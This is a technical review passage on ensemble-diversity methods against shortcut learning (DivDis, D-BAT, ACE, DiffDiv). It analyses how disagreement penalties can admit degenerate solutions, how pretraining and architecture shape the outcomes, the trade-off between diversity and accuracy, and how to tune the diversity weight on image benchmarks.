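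The obvious remedy is to add a confidence term, such as the entropy of each head's predictions on target inputs. This would add 0.69 to the loss for each input on which a head splits its prediction evenly between two classes. Daniels and colleagues criticize DivDis for lacking such a term and link this to its relatively poor accuracy on the two concepts together in natural datasets. Their method, ACE, differs from DivDis in other ways too, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of confidence.

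A confidence term has no effect on the reversing member, whose predictions are already confident. With the term, DivDis can still reach zero mutual information in another way, using confident labels.

### Unrelated features and random labels

Let U be a feature unrelated to the task, such as whether the photograph is bright or dark. Half of the target photographs are bright, independently of the animal and the ground. The second member predicts B for photographs from the first camera and U for photographs from the second.

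This member's target labels are balanced and independent of the first member's, so the mutual information is zero at every mix rate r, while the ideal pair reaches zero only at r = 0.5. The members disagree on half of the target inputs, so ACE's loss is also zero for any total bound up to 0.5. D-BAT's loss is lower with the reversing member than with this one, but for r below 0.5 it is still lower with this one than with the ideal pair.

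According to Daniels and colleagues, one of ACE's two fundamental limitations is that members may learn to disagree based on unrelated features as long as they perform well on the source data.

A large network could instead memorize a random label for each target photograph in the training set. These labels would have the same statistics on those photographs, but they wouldn't determine the member's answers on new ones. Measuring the penalty on held-out target data can therefore reveal memorization, but not the use of brightness, which works equally well on new photographs.

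### Mixtures of two features

In the fourth degenerate solution, a member adds up the evidence from both features, which doesn't require distinguishing source data from target data. Suppose the features vary in strength because the animal and the ground each take up more of some images than others. The member gives the right label when the features agree, as they do in all the source data, and follows the stronger one when they conflict.

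If each feature is stronger in half of the conflict inputs, this member disagrees with "predict B" on a share r/2 of the target data. Their mutual information is $1-H(r/2)$ bits, compared with $1-H(r)$ for the ideal pair, so it is lower than the ideal pair's whenever r is above two thirds. At r = 1, it is zero, while the ideal pair's is one bit. At that mix rate on the toy task, the penalty selects this member, which has a diagonal boundary.

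D-BAT favors the ideal pair over the mixture at every mix rate above zero, because "predict A" disagrees with the first member twice as often. Under ACE, the mixture can meet a total bound of up to r/2 without loss, so only a bound close to the true mix rate excludes it. ACE also favors boundaries in sparse regions, which may help if few photographs show the two features at nearly equal strength.

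The table compares the four constructions with the ideal second member at r = 0.5. The mutual information values assume full confidence, except for the undecided head, and the D-BAT loss values assume a confidence of 0.99.

| Second member | Mutual information (bits) | D-BAT loss | Largest total ACE bound filled without loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Predict A" (ideal) | 0 | 1.97 | 0.5 |
| Reverses B on target inputs | 1 | 0.02 | 1 |
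| Undecided on target inputs | 0 | 0.69 | none |
| Follows brightness on target inputs | 0 | 1.97 | 0.5 |
| Mixes A and B | 0.19 | 2.95 | 0.25 |

The member that follows brightness has the same values as the ideal member in every column.

### Why the penalties cannot identify the right rule

The tie arises because all three penalties depend only on the members' predictions. Exchanging a member's answers between suitable target inputs therefore leaves every penalty unchanged.

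With eight target photographs, two of each kind, "predict B" labels the four on sand as camels and the four on grass as cows. "Predict A" disagrees with it on two photographs in each group. There are six ways to choose two photographs out of four, so 6 × 6 = 36 labelings disagree with "predict B" on two photographs in each group. At equal confidence, they all have the same mutual information, D-BAT loss and ACE loss, but only one of them is "predict A". With 1,000 photographs in the same proportions, about $10^{298}$ labelings tie.

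The source labels can break this tie, but only if the network applies the same rule to source and target photographs. A rule that fits the source labels and ignores the camera must label a cow on grass as a cow and a camel on sand as a camel. This fixes the predictions on four of the eight photographs, so the four disagreements have to fall on the conflict inputs, and only "predict A" remains. The loss doesn't require this consistency, so it has to come from the learner's inductive bias, meaning the rules that a given architecture, starting point and training procedure tend to produce.

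Benoit and colleagues make the same argument about whole ensembles. Their Hadamard-code proof covers two classes, and they extend it to any prime number of classes $q$ when the number of target inputs $n$ is a power of $q$. In that case, there are $qn-1$ labelings such that any two agree on at most $1/q$ of the inputs and each is correct on at most $1/q$. With three classes and 81 inputs, there are 242 such labelings, each correct on at most a third of the inputs.

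### What trained networks find

These proofs show that useless solutions exist, but they don't show that training finds them. Benoit and colleagues therefore tested whether the members that D-BAT and DivDis find are arbitrary. They trained two new networks on a trained member's labels, starting from different weights, and measured how often the two agreed on unseen images. A high agreement score means networks of this kind extend the labeling consistently. For comparison, they also scored the true labels and a labeling that was correct on the source data but random on the target data.

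The CIFAR-10 task divided the ten classes into two groups of five. In the source data, an artificial labeling that is easy for the networks to learn matched the true labeling completely. All the members in the table started from random weights.

| Labeling | CIFAR-10 agreement score | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Waterbirds agreement score | Waterbirds worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
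| Random on target data | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT, second member | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis, better head | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The members' labels were clearly not random, but they were mostly not the intended ones. Fully connected networks and vision transformers gave similar results on CIFAR-10, with scores of 0.85 to 0.90 and accuracies of 56% to 59%. These results make memorized labels an unlikely explanation for the failures. They don't show whether the members used an unrelated feature or the original shortcut, since networks would extend either one consistently.

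#### Pretraining

The starting weights made a large difference to worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with complete correlation, as the next table shows. Some networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs with labels, and others on the same photographs without labels.

| Network and starting weights | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second member | DivDis, better head |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, random | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
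| ResNet-50, ImageNet without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| Vision transformer, random | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet without labels (DINO) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet without labels (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| Vision transformer, ImageNet with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |

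The same ResNet-50 with the same penalty gained more than 45 points from better starting weights. ImageNet's labels include many kinds of bird, so a network trained on them probably already represents birds well. The penalty then only has to make a member use that feature, which is easier than making it learn the feature from scratch. Pretraining alone was not enough, since training without the penalty never exceeded 36%.

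No simple rule predicts which network will work. The transformer pretrained with MAE had the highest ImageNet accuracy of those tested, but it was not the best for either method. DINO weights worked moderately well with D-BAT and failed with DivDis. On Office-Home, a dataset of household items in 65 classes, the penalty mattered much less than the network. With the label-pretrained transformer, D-BAT's second member reached 79.2%, compared with 75.9% for ordinary training of the same network. With the next best network, D-BAT's second member reached 61.9%.

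As with DivDis, adding more members to D-BAT did not compensate for a less suitable network. On Waterbirds, using the transformer pretrained with labels, D-BAT's second member reached 57.2%, but the third, fourth and fifth each reached only about 45%.

#### Architecture

In another experiment, Benoit and colleagues made the best architecture depend on the unlabeled data. They again used two groups of CIFAR-10 classes, now with two artificial labelings. Fully connected networks favored one labeling, and ResNet-18 favored the other. The source data contained only images on which both labelings matched the true labels.

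In the first target set, the true label was always the opposite of the fully connected network's preferred labeling and unrelated to ResNet-18's, so the mix rate was 1 for the fully connected network and 0.5 for ResNet-18. D-BAT reached 89.2% accuracy with the fully connected network and 56.7% with ResNet-18. In the second target set, the two labelings exchanged roles, and accuracy was 55.4% with the fully connected network and 77.0% with ResNet-18. A vision transformer and ResNet-18 showed the same pattern, with respective accuracies of 76.4% and 58.1% on one set and 68.1% and 79.0% on the other.

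The penalty and the source labels did not change, so the differences came from what each architecture learned first and how that related to the target data. The high accuracies should be interpreted with some caution, because the test images had the same mix rates as the target data. Where the mix rate is 1, reversing the first member's answer also gives the correct answer. To do this, the network would have to recognize target images, which is probably hard here because all the images come from CIFAR-10.

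### Target inputs that resemble the source data

Three of the four constructions depend on telling source from target, so one remedy is to make that difficult. Ideally, the target set comes from the same camera as the source and differs only in how it combines the features. Waterbirds comes close because both of its sets consist of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The images that join digits to vehicles or clothing also come close. Success on these benchmarks may therefore be weak evidence of success with unlabeled data from a different hospital or camera.

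Features that resemble each other are harmful because they lower the mix rate. *Agree to Disagree* gives this as one reason for its very small weight on Camelyon17, and network size as the other. But the best weight for the same network, a ResNet-50, was a hundred times larger on Waterbirds, so size can't explain the difference. A small weight could also be preferable if the tissue images reveal which hospital they came from, and the chosen weights don't distinguish this explanation from feature resemblance.

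The extreme version of this remedy creates each disagreement input from a source input. For a training point $x$, Pagliardini and colleagues look for the small change

$$\delta^*=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathcal{A}_{x+\delta}(f_1,f_2)$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is D-BAT's agreement loss and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. A few steps of gradient descent on the input find it. The second member then trains to disagree with the first at $x+\delta^*$.

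On the two-dimensional task, this method produced a second member with a different and more complex boundary. Each point has only two coordinates, so moving it far enough to change one member's answer means changing a feature. The method fails with deep networks on images because a tiny change in pixels is enough to change the answer, and the altered photograph still shows a cow on grass. Since the members already disagree on that photograph, the agreement loss is low and does little to make the second member learn about the animal.

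### Matching source and target features

Another remedy leaves the target data unchanged and removes the difference from the network's internal features. Daniels and colleagues suggest adding a penalty on the distance between the source and target feature distributions, a technique from domain adaptation, the field that adapts models to new data. If the features have the same distribution in both sets, the network cannot use them to tell which camera took an image. Daniels and colleagues leave this to future work, so its value for disagreement methods is still unsettled.

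In the two-feature example, A always equals B in the source data, but they differ on a share r of target inputs. A feature extractor that represents both features therefore has different output distributions in the two sets, while one that represents only A or only B can match the distributions perfectly. If the heads share an extractor, strict matching would push it to discard one of the features they need, and simplicity bias suggests it would discard the animal.

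*Agree to Disagree* makes a similar point about colored digits, where matching features alone is insufficient. A classifier that uses only color has features that do not depend on the dataset, but the ensemble needs both color and shape.

Separate extractors would avoid the conflict. One member could represent A and another B, each with the same distribution in both datasets. Neither could reverse its answer, remain undecided or switch to brightness only on target inputs. Matching would also discourage a mixture, because its combined score is often near zero on conflict inputs but rarely near zero on source inputs. However, this assumes that each feature is equally common in both datasets. In a target set where 98% of the faces have the same hair color, matching to a more balanced source set would distort the correct feature.

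### Images from a diffusion model

Scimeca and colleagues trained ensemble members to disagree on generated images, which can provide new combinations of features without the need to collect data. In the 2025 version of their study, they call the method DiffDiv. Its diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images step by step and produces useful new combinations only if training stops at the right point.

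To find out when that is, the researchers trained a near-perfect classifier on the full dataset of colored shapes, which contains all combinations, and applied it to images the diffusion model generated at different stages of its training. Early images often had new combinations but did not look like the data. In a middle stage, before the model began to reproduce the correlation, new combinations were less frequent but the images were realistic.

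They used the disagreement of the resulting ensembles to choose generative models trained for 100 epochs on the shapes, 800 on the UTKFace portraits and 1,200 on CelebA. This doesn't require a classifier trained on uncorrelated data, but members that reverse their answers on generated images also disagree a great deal, so high disagreement doesn't show that the images contain useful combinations. Generated images may also carry traces of the generator, which could play the same role as the camera in the example.

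On the disagreement measures that the penalties use, DiffDiv's ensembles were almost always within 5% of the diversity achieved with real uncorrelated images, and typically more than 50% above ensembles without a penalty. The features the members relied on changed much less. The table gives the share of 100 members that still relied mainly on the shortcut, followed by average accuracy on data like the source data.

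| Penalty on generated images | Shapes (shortcut: color) | UTKFace (shortcut: ethnicity) | CelebA (shortcut: pale skin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100%; 100% | 100%; 92.0% | 100%; 85.7% |
| Reversed cross-entropy | 96%; 85.6% | 94%; 83.6% | 99%; 74.5% |
| Mutual information | 94%; 91.6% | 98%; 82.6% | 100%; 85.7% |
| KL divergence | 89%; 78.6% | 94%; 83.7% | 96%; 67.2% |
| Absolute distance from the average | 89%; 78.4% | 77%; 81.6% | 92%; 65.9% |
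| Squared distance from the average | 93%; 76.2% | 83%; 75.7% | 91%; 65.0% |

The paper's abstract says the method is enough to remove dependence on shortcuts, but at least 77% of members kept the shortcut in every case. With reversed cross-entropy on CelebA, accuracy fell by 11 points while 99 of 100 members still relied on skin tone.

Scimeca and colleagues classified members coarsely. They tested each member on sets where only one feature predicted the label, and assigned it to the feature with the highest accuracy. A member could therefore count as relying on the shortcut even if it had partly learned a second feature, or as no longer relying on it even if its accuracy was close to chance on every feature. Accuracy on features other than the shortcut did rise with every penalty, by 2.9% to 8.2% on the shapes, 3.4% to 5.0% on UTKFace and 0.5% to 2.0% on CelebA.

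Most members also relied on the shortcut when trained to disagree on real uncorrelated images, so the quality of the generated images explains only part of the shortfall. They satisfied the disagreement penalty while still relying mainly on the feature they would have learned without it.

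## The trade-off between diversity and accuracy

When two members of an ensemble disagree on an input in a two-class problem, one of them is wrong. Training members to disagree more therefore adds mistakes, unless the new disagreements fall on inputs that both members used to get wrong. Whether the added mistakes matter depends on which accuracy a paper reports, since a disagreement objective can lower the members' average accuracy while giving the user a better member to choose.

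### Errors and disagreement

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be two members' error rates on the target data, $d$ their disagreement rate and $w$ the share of inputs that both get wrong. With two classes there are only three cases:

| Case | Share of target inputs | Errors made by the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 1 − d − w | 0 |
| One right, one wrong | d | 1 |
| Both wrong | w | 2 |

Adding up the errors gives

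$$e_1+e_2=d+2w$$

If one member is 95% accurate and the two disagree on every input, then $w$ is zero and the other member is only 5% accurate. Training with D-BAT's loss pushes toward this outcome when the first member is already good.

The identity also shows how much disagreement is useful. Since $w$ can't be negative or larger than $e_1$, the second member's error is at least the difference between $d$ and $e_1$. A perfect second member disagrees with the first exactly where the first is wrong, so $d=e_1$. In the two-feature example with A as the intended feature, "predict B" has an error rate of $r$, and "predict A" disagrees with it on a share $r$ of the inputs. If the first member has an error rate of 5%, disagreeing with it is useful on only 5% of the inputs.

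With more than two classes, both members can be wrong and still disagree, so their errors sum to at least $d$. The average error of any ensemble is therefore at least half its average pairwise disagreement.

### Average member, ensemble and best member

On a two-class task, the average accuracy of two members is $1-w-d/2$, where $w$ is the fraction of examples both get wrong and $d$ is the fraction on which they disagree. Average accuracy therefore falls by half a percentage point for every percentage point of disagreement that doesn't remove a shared error. The better member can still be perfect at any value of $d$.

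The combined ensemble averages the members' probabilities, and its accuracy is between $1-w-d$ and $1-w$. Where the members disagree, the more confident one decides the label. If both are equally confident, breaking ties at random gives exactly the average member's accuracy. For the ideal pair at r = 0.5, the average member is 75% accurate and the best member is 100% accurate, while the ensemble's accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 100%.

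The best member is useful only if the user can identify it, and disagreement makes that easier. For the ideal pair, the label of any one conflict input is enough to show which member is better. Lee and colleagues confirmed this on images that join digits to vehicles. When they labeled the input with the most disagreement, that one label was enough to pick the better head, whereas choosing inputs at random worked with 32 labels.

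### The ambiguity decomposition

The usual argument for diverse ensembles rests on a formula that Anders Krogh and Jesper Vedelsby published in the mid-1990s, in work that Daniels and colleagues cite as an early case for diversity. For members with outputs $f_1,\dots,f_K$, average output $\bar f$ and true value $y$,

$$(\bar f-y)^2=\frac1K\sum_i(f_i-y)^2-\frac1K\sum_i(f_i-\bar f)^2$$

The ensemble's squared error equals the members' average squared error minus their spread around the mean, called the ambiguity. The minus sign makes it look as if more diversity always helps. But the members' average error usually rises along with their spread, as this table shows for two members and a single input:

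| Probabilities given to the right label | Average error | Ambiguity | Ensemble error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 and 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1.0 and 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 |

Moving from the first row to the second adds diversity but doesn't change the ensemble's error, which depends only on the mean. The pair in the third row does worse than two members that are both right and better than two that are both wrong.

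If both members are fully confident, the ensemble's squared error is 0 where both are right, 1/4 where they disagree and 1 where both are wrong. A new disagreement therefore raises the error by 1/4 if both members were right and lowers it by 3/4 if both were wrong. Disagreement spread at random helps the ensemble only if the members were both wrong on more than a quarter of the affected inputs. Two copies of "predict B" meet that condition when r is above 0.25, but two good classifiers on familiar data do not.

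*Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (2023) reports that encouraging diversity harmed ensembles of large networks because most of their predictions were already confident and correct. It did not harm ensembles of small networks, which make more wrong or uncertain predictions that diversity can improve. The paper attributes the harm to the fact that probabilities cannot exceed 1. If two members both give the correct label a probability of 0.99, neither can go much higher, so making them differ by 0.4 would lower their average to at most 0.8.

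This finding suggests that penalties applied to every prediction can do harm. DivDis, D-BAT and ACE apply their penalties to separate target inputs, on the assumption that shared errors are common there. These penalties should do the same harm if the first member already generalizes well to those inputs.

#### A diversity term with either sign

If diversity can help or harm, a method could use the data to choose whether to encourage or discourage it. Cui, Huang and Abeynayake (2026), in *Ensemble Diversity Optimization for Subjective Supervision*, tune the sign of the diversity term. They cite a 2023 proof by Wood and colleagues that losses such as cross-entropy also have an exact decomposition with a diversity term, but note that it doesn't directly supply a training method.

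The researchers used four datasets of texts that several people had labeled for misogyny, abuse, hate speech or offensiveness. The ensemble has to match the distribution of those people's labels. The researchers trained the members and then froze them, so the diversity term could change only how many members the ensemble used (up to ten) and how much weight each one got.

Encouraging and suppressing disagreement were compared on each dataset with three versions of the cross-entropy loss. Encouraging it gave a lower test cross-entropy in seven of the twelve comparisons, and suppressing it did so in the other five. The better choice could change even within one dataset. On posts about Brexit, encouraging disagreement lowered cross-entropy from 0.449 to 0.347 when the loss was computed on one randomly drawn member's prediction, but raised it from 0.374 to 0.662 when the loss was computed on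 the averaged prediction.

Because the ensemble members are frozen, they cannot learn new features. The study is therefore evidence about combining members, and it gives no reason to expect the same amount of diversity to suit every dataset.

### Evidence on each quantity

Teney and colleagues report all three accuracies for their dot-product penalty on input gradients. One of their datasets, Biased Activity Recognition (BAR), has photographs of six activities, with settings that differ between training and test. Climbing, for example, is on rock in the training photographs and on ice in the test photographs. The other dataset, PACS, has seven classes of object in four visual styles, and each test uses a style absent from training. The PACS figures below are averages over the four styles. Every collection has 64 members.

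| Dataset and method | Average member | Ensemble | Best member |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAR, random seeds only | 62.0% | 63.1% | 64.9% |
| BAR, dot-product penalty | 64.4% | 66.1% | 67.1% |
| PACS, random seeds only | 82.0% | 82.0% | 82.9% |
| PACS, dot-product penalty | 82.9% | 82.5% | 84.2% |

The average member made fewer errors on both datasets. Teney and colleagues explain that ordinary training finds the simplest rule, so any other rule is more complex, and on BAR the complex rules happen to work better. They say this benefit is not universal. On PACS, the ensemble trained with the penalty did slightly worse than its average member. The penalty did not help on the photograph style, where the best ordinary member already reached 96.2%.

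Spectral decoupling, which penalizes large output scores, also achieved most of the gain on BAR without encouraging the ensemble members to differ. Its best member reached 67.0% accuracy, and the ensemble reached 65.2%.

The best-member figures should be read with some caution because the researchers used test labels to pick the best of 64 models. On BAR, even when models differed only in their random seeds, the best was 2.9 points above the average, so the fair comparison is between the best member of the diverse ensemble and the best member of the ordinary one. Teney and colleagues also took the best member on PACS art images and used it to detect horses and people in another dataset, VLCS. Its AUROC was 79.7%, compared with 74.6% for the best ordinary member, so its advantage carried over to new images.

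#### Two members trained with D-BAT

*Agree to Disagree* reports best-member and ensemble accuracy for pairs of models. It picks the best member by validation accuracy, which is closer to what a user could do.

| Dataset | Ordinary, best | Ordinary, ensemble | D-BAT, best | D-BAT, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.7% | 87.5% |
| Office-Home | 50.4% | 52.0% | 51.1% | 52.7% |
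| Camelyon17, unlabeled images from the test hospital | 80.3% | 80.9% | 93.1% | 91.9% |
| Camelyon17, unlabeled images from another hospital | 80.3% | 80.9% | 88.8% | 85.9% |

Where D-BAT helped most, its best member beat its ensemble, presumably because the weaker member pulled the average down. On Camelyon17 (last row), averaging the two members scored 2.9 points lower than using the best one alone. On Office-Home, D-BAT barely changed the members, and averaging them added 1.6 points with or without D-BAT.

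The penalty can also reduce accuracy on data similar to the source data. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the accuracy of four-member ensembles on the known classes by 0.8 points, although it applied only to images from other classes. On the easier task of telling handwritten 0s from 1s, D-BAT pairs and ordinary pairs both reached about 99% accuracy.

The same paper found a harsher trade-off for the dot-product penalty with two members. Each image combined a 0 or 1 with a 7 or 9, and the second digit is harder to use. Settings that kept ordinary test accuracy near 100% barely improved accuracy on images where the easier digit was random. Settings that traded some ordinary accuracy for accuracy on those images produced no pair that learned either digit particularly well. D-BAT's second member scored highly on both measures. The comparison favors D-BAT because it had suitable unlabeled images and because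 Teney and colleagues normally use many more than two members.

### The effect of ensemble size

*Agree to Disagree* found that D-BAT ensembles of up to five members were more accurate than ordinary ensembles of the same size, while Benoit and colleagues found no meaningful gain from more than two members. The results are compatible because *Agree to Disagree* measured the combined ensemble and Benoit and colleagues measured the best member.

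The best member of a D-BAT ensemble cannot get worse as the ensemble grows, because training a new member leaves the earlier ones unchanged. On Office-Home, its accuracy stayed at 62.6% from three members to five, and on Waterbirds no later member beat the second. DivDis trains its heads together, so adding a head can harm the others. The accuracy of its best head on Office-Home fell from 54.6% with three heads to 53.1% with five.

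With the gradient penalty, increasing the ensemble from 8 to 64 members on BAR raised the best member's accuracy from 66.8% to 67.1% and the ensemble's from 65.9% to 66.1%, but lowered the average member's from 64.9% to 64.4%. These changes are small compared with the benefit of extra members on the four-block collages, which contain four separate features to find.

Teney and colleagues suggest that the number of members affects how finely training divides the features. With too few members, one may mix a reliable feature with a misleading one. With too many, several may each learn only part of the reliable rule, so no single member is the right one to choose.

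If a larger two-class ensemble has an even number of members and they disagree as much as possible, half of them are wrong on every input. The average member is therefore 50% accurate, and every majority vote is a tie.

### Choosing the diversity weight

The diversity weight determines how far training moves toward the disagreement that the penalty favors. The values in *Agree to Disagree* run from 1 down to one millionth:

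| Task | Network | Diversity weight |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, five classes | ResNet-18 | 0.2 |
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 0.0001 |
| Office-Home | ResNet-18 | 0.00001 |
| Camelyon17 | ResNet-50 | 0.000001 |

The paper gives large networks and target data close to the source data as its two reasons for small weights. Network size cannot be the main factor in this table, since the two ResNet-18 weights differ by a factor of 20,000. The CIFAR-10 ensembles also had a different purpose, which was to flag unfamiliar images, and more disagreement is useful in itself for that task.

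For the other three datasets, Pagliardini and colleagues chose the weight with the highest validation accuracy averaged over both members. The first member doesn't depend on the weight, so this selects the most accurate second member. By the identity, this rule discourages disagreement much above the first member's error rate. It also requires labeled data that resembles the target data, which for Camelyon17 came from a separate hospital.

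#### A weight of one millionth

D-BAT's largest gain on natural images was on Camelyon17, where it used the smallest weight on the disagreement penalty. The paper's figures allow an estimate of how much disagreement the penalty imposed, though this estimate is an inference.

Suppose the first member had the 80.3% accuracy of ordinary training and the second was the member with 93.1% accuracy. Their error rates would be 19.7% and 6.9%, so their disagreement rate would lie between the difference and the sum of these, or about 13% to 27%. This is far from the complete disagreement that minimizes D-BAT's loss. If the members had disagreed on every example, the second would have been 19.7% accurate.

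The penalty may have caused even less than that. For a confident first member, the slope of the agreement loss with respect to the second member's score is at most 1, so the weight reduces it to at most one millionth. The source loss has a larger slope until the second member gives the correct label a probability of 0.999999. The penalty therefore has almost no effect on images common to both hospitals.

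On images unlike the source data, the source loss does not counteract the penalty, but the penalty's effect is still tiny. Over a million training steps with the paper's learning rate of 0.001 and momentum of 0.9, the penalty would move the network's parameters by about 0.01 times the gradient of the agreement loss. A change that small could still lead training to a different solution among many that fit the labels equally well, but it seems unlikely to make a network learn a feature it would otherwise ignore.

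Alternatively, the unlabeled images may have helped in some way other than through disagreement. ResNet-50 normally contains batch normalization layers, which rescale features using averages over the images that pass through the network. If those averages included images from the test hospital, the second member could have adapted to that hospital's images without disagreeing about any of them. Unlabeled images can help without a disagreement penalty. In Lee and colleagues' comparison on Camelyon17, a self-training method called NoisyStudent reached 86.7%.

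The search over weights doesn't show whether disagreement helps, because the best weight, one millionth, was also the smallest tried. An even smaller weight, or zero, might have done as well. A useful control would set the weight to zero and still pass the unlabeled images through the network. Until someone runs it, the jump from 80.3% to 93.1% is good evidence that the whole training procedure works, but only weak evidence that disagreement caused the improvement.

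#### Tuning without target labels

Lee and colleagues claim that labeled source data is enough to tune DivDis. They trained it on the standard Waterbirds data, varying the diversity weight from 1 to 1,000 and the weight on the term that controls label frequencies from 0.1 to 100. Settings that gave high average accuracy on source data also tended to give high average and worst-group accuracy on target data. They found the same pattern on CelebA.

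Stable tuning doesn't guarantee a good result, however. On CelebA, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 55.0% whether it was tuned on average or worst-group accuracy. Just Train Twice reached 81.1% when tuned on worst-group accuracy, which requires group labels, but 40.6% when tuned on average accuracy. DivDis therefore did better than Just Train Twice only when group labels were unavailable for tuning.

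Both datasets also contain some source images in which the two features conflict. In Waterbirds, these are 240 of the 4,795 source images (5%), so source accuracy carries some information about the intended feature. Daniels and colleagues expect the relationship not to hold when the features are completely correlated, because a member that learns only the shortcut then has perfect source accuracy. Source accuracy can still reveal a weight so large that members misclassify source data, but not one that is too small.

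They prefer the total validation loss, which includes disagreement on held-out target inputs. To make different settings comparable, they always count the disagreement loss with a weight of 1, whatever weight was used in training. They then measured how well each criterion tracked test performance on five datasets with complete correlation:

| Method | Total validation loss | Source validation loss alone |
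|---|---|---|
| ACE | Almost perfect guide | Misleading: lower loss went with higher test error |
| DivDis | Good guide only near its preferred mix rate | Roughly no relationship |
| D-BAT | Good guide only near its preferred mix rate | Strong guide |

For DivDis, the results in the right-hand column contradict the claim that source data is enough, at least when the correlation is complete. A plausible explanation for D-BAT's result is that, at most mix rates, members can reduce its penalty by contradicting labels that the source data determines, and the source loss indicates how much they do this.

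The fixed weight of 1 suits ACE, whose disagreement loss can reach zero for the ideal pair if the bound is valid. For D-BAT, this weight rewards too much disagreement whenever the mix rate is below 1. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that D-BAT usually needs a smaller weight. They still chose D-BAT's weight by total validation loss because they lacked a principled alternative, and used source loss only to choose checkpoints. The resulting weights ranged from 0.01 to 0.3, much larger than the values that *Agree to Disagree* chose for its natural images using labeled validation data.
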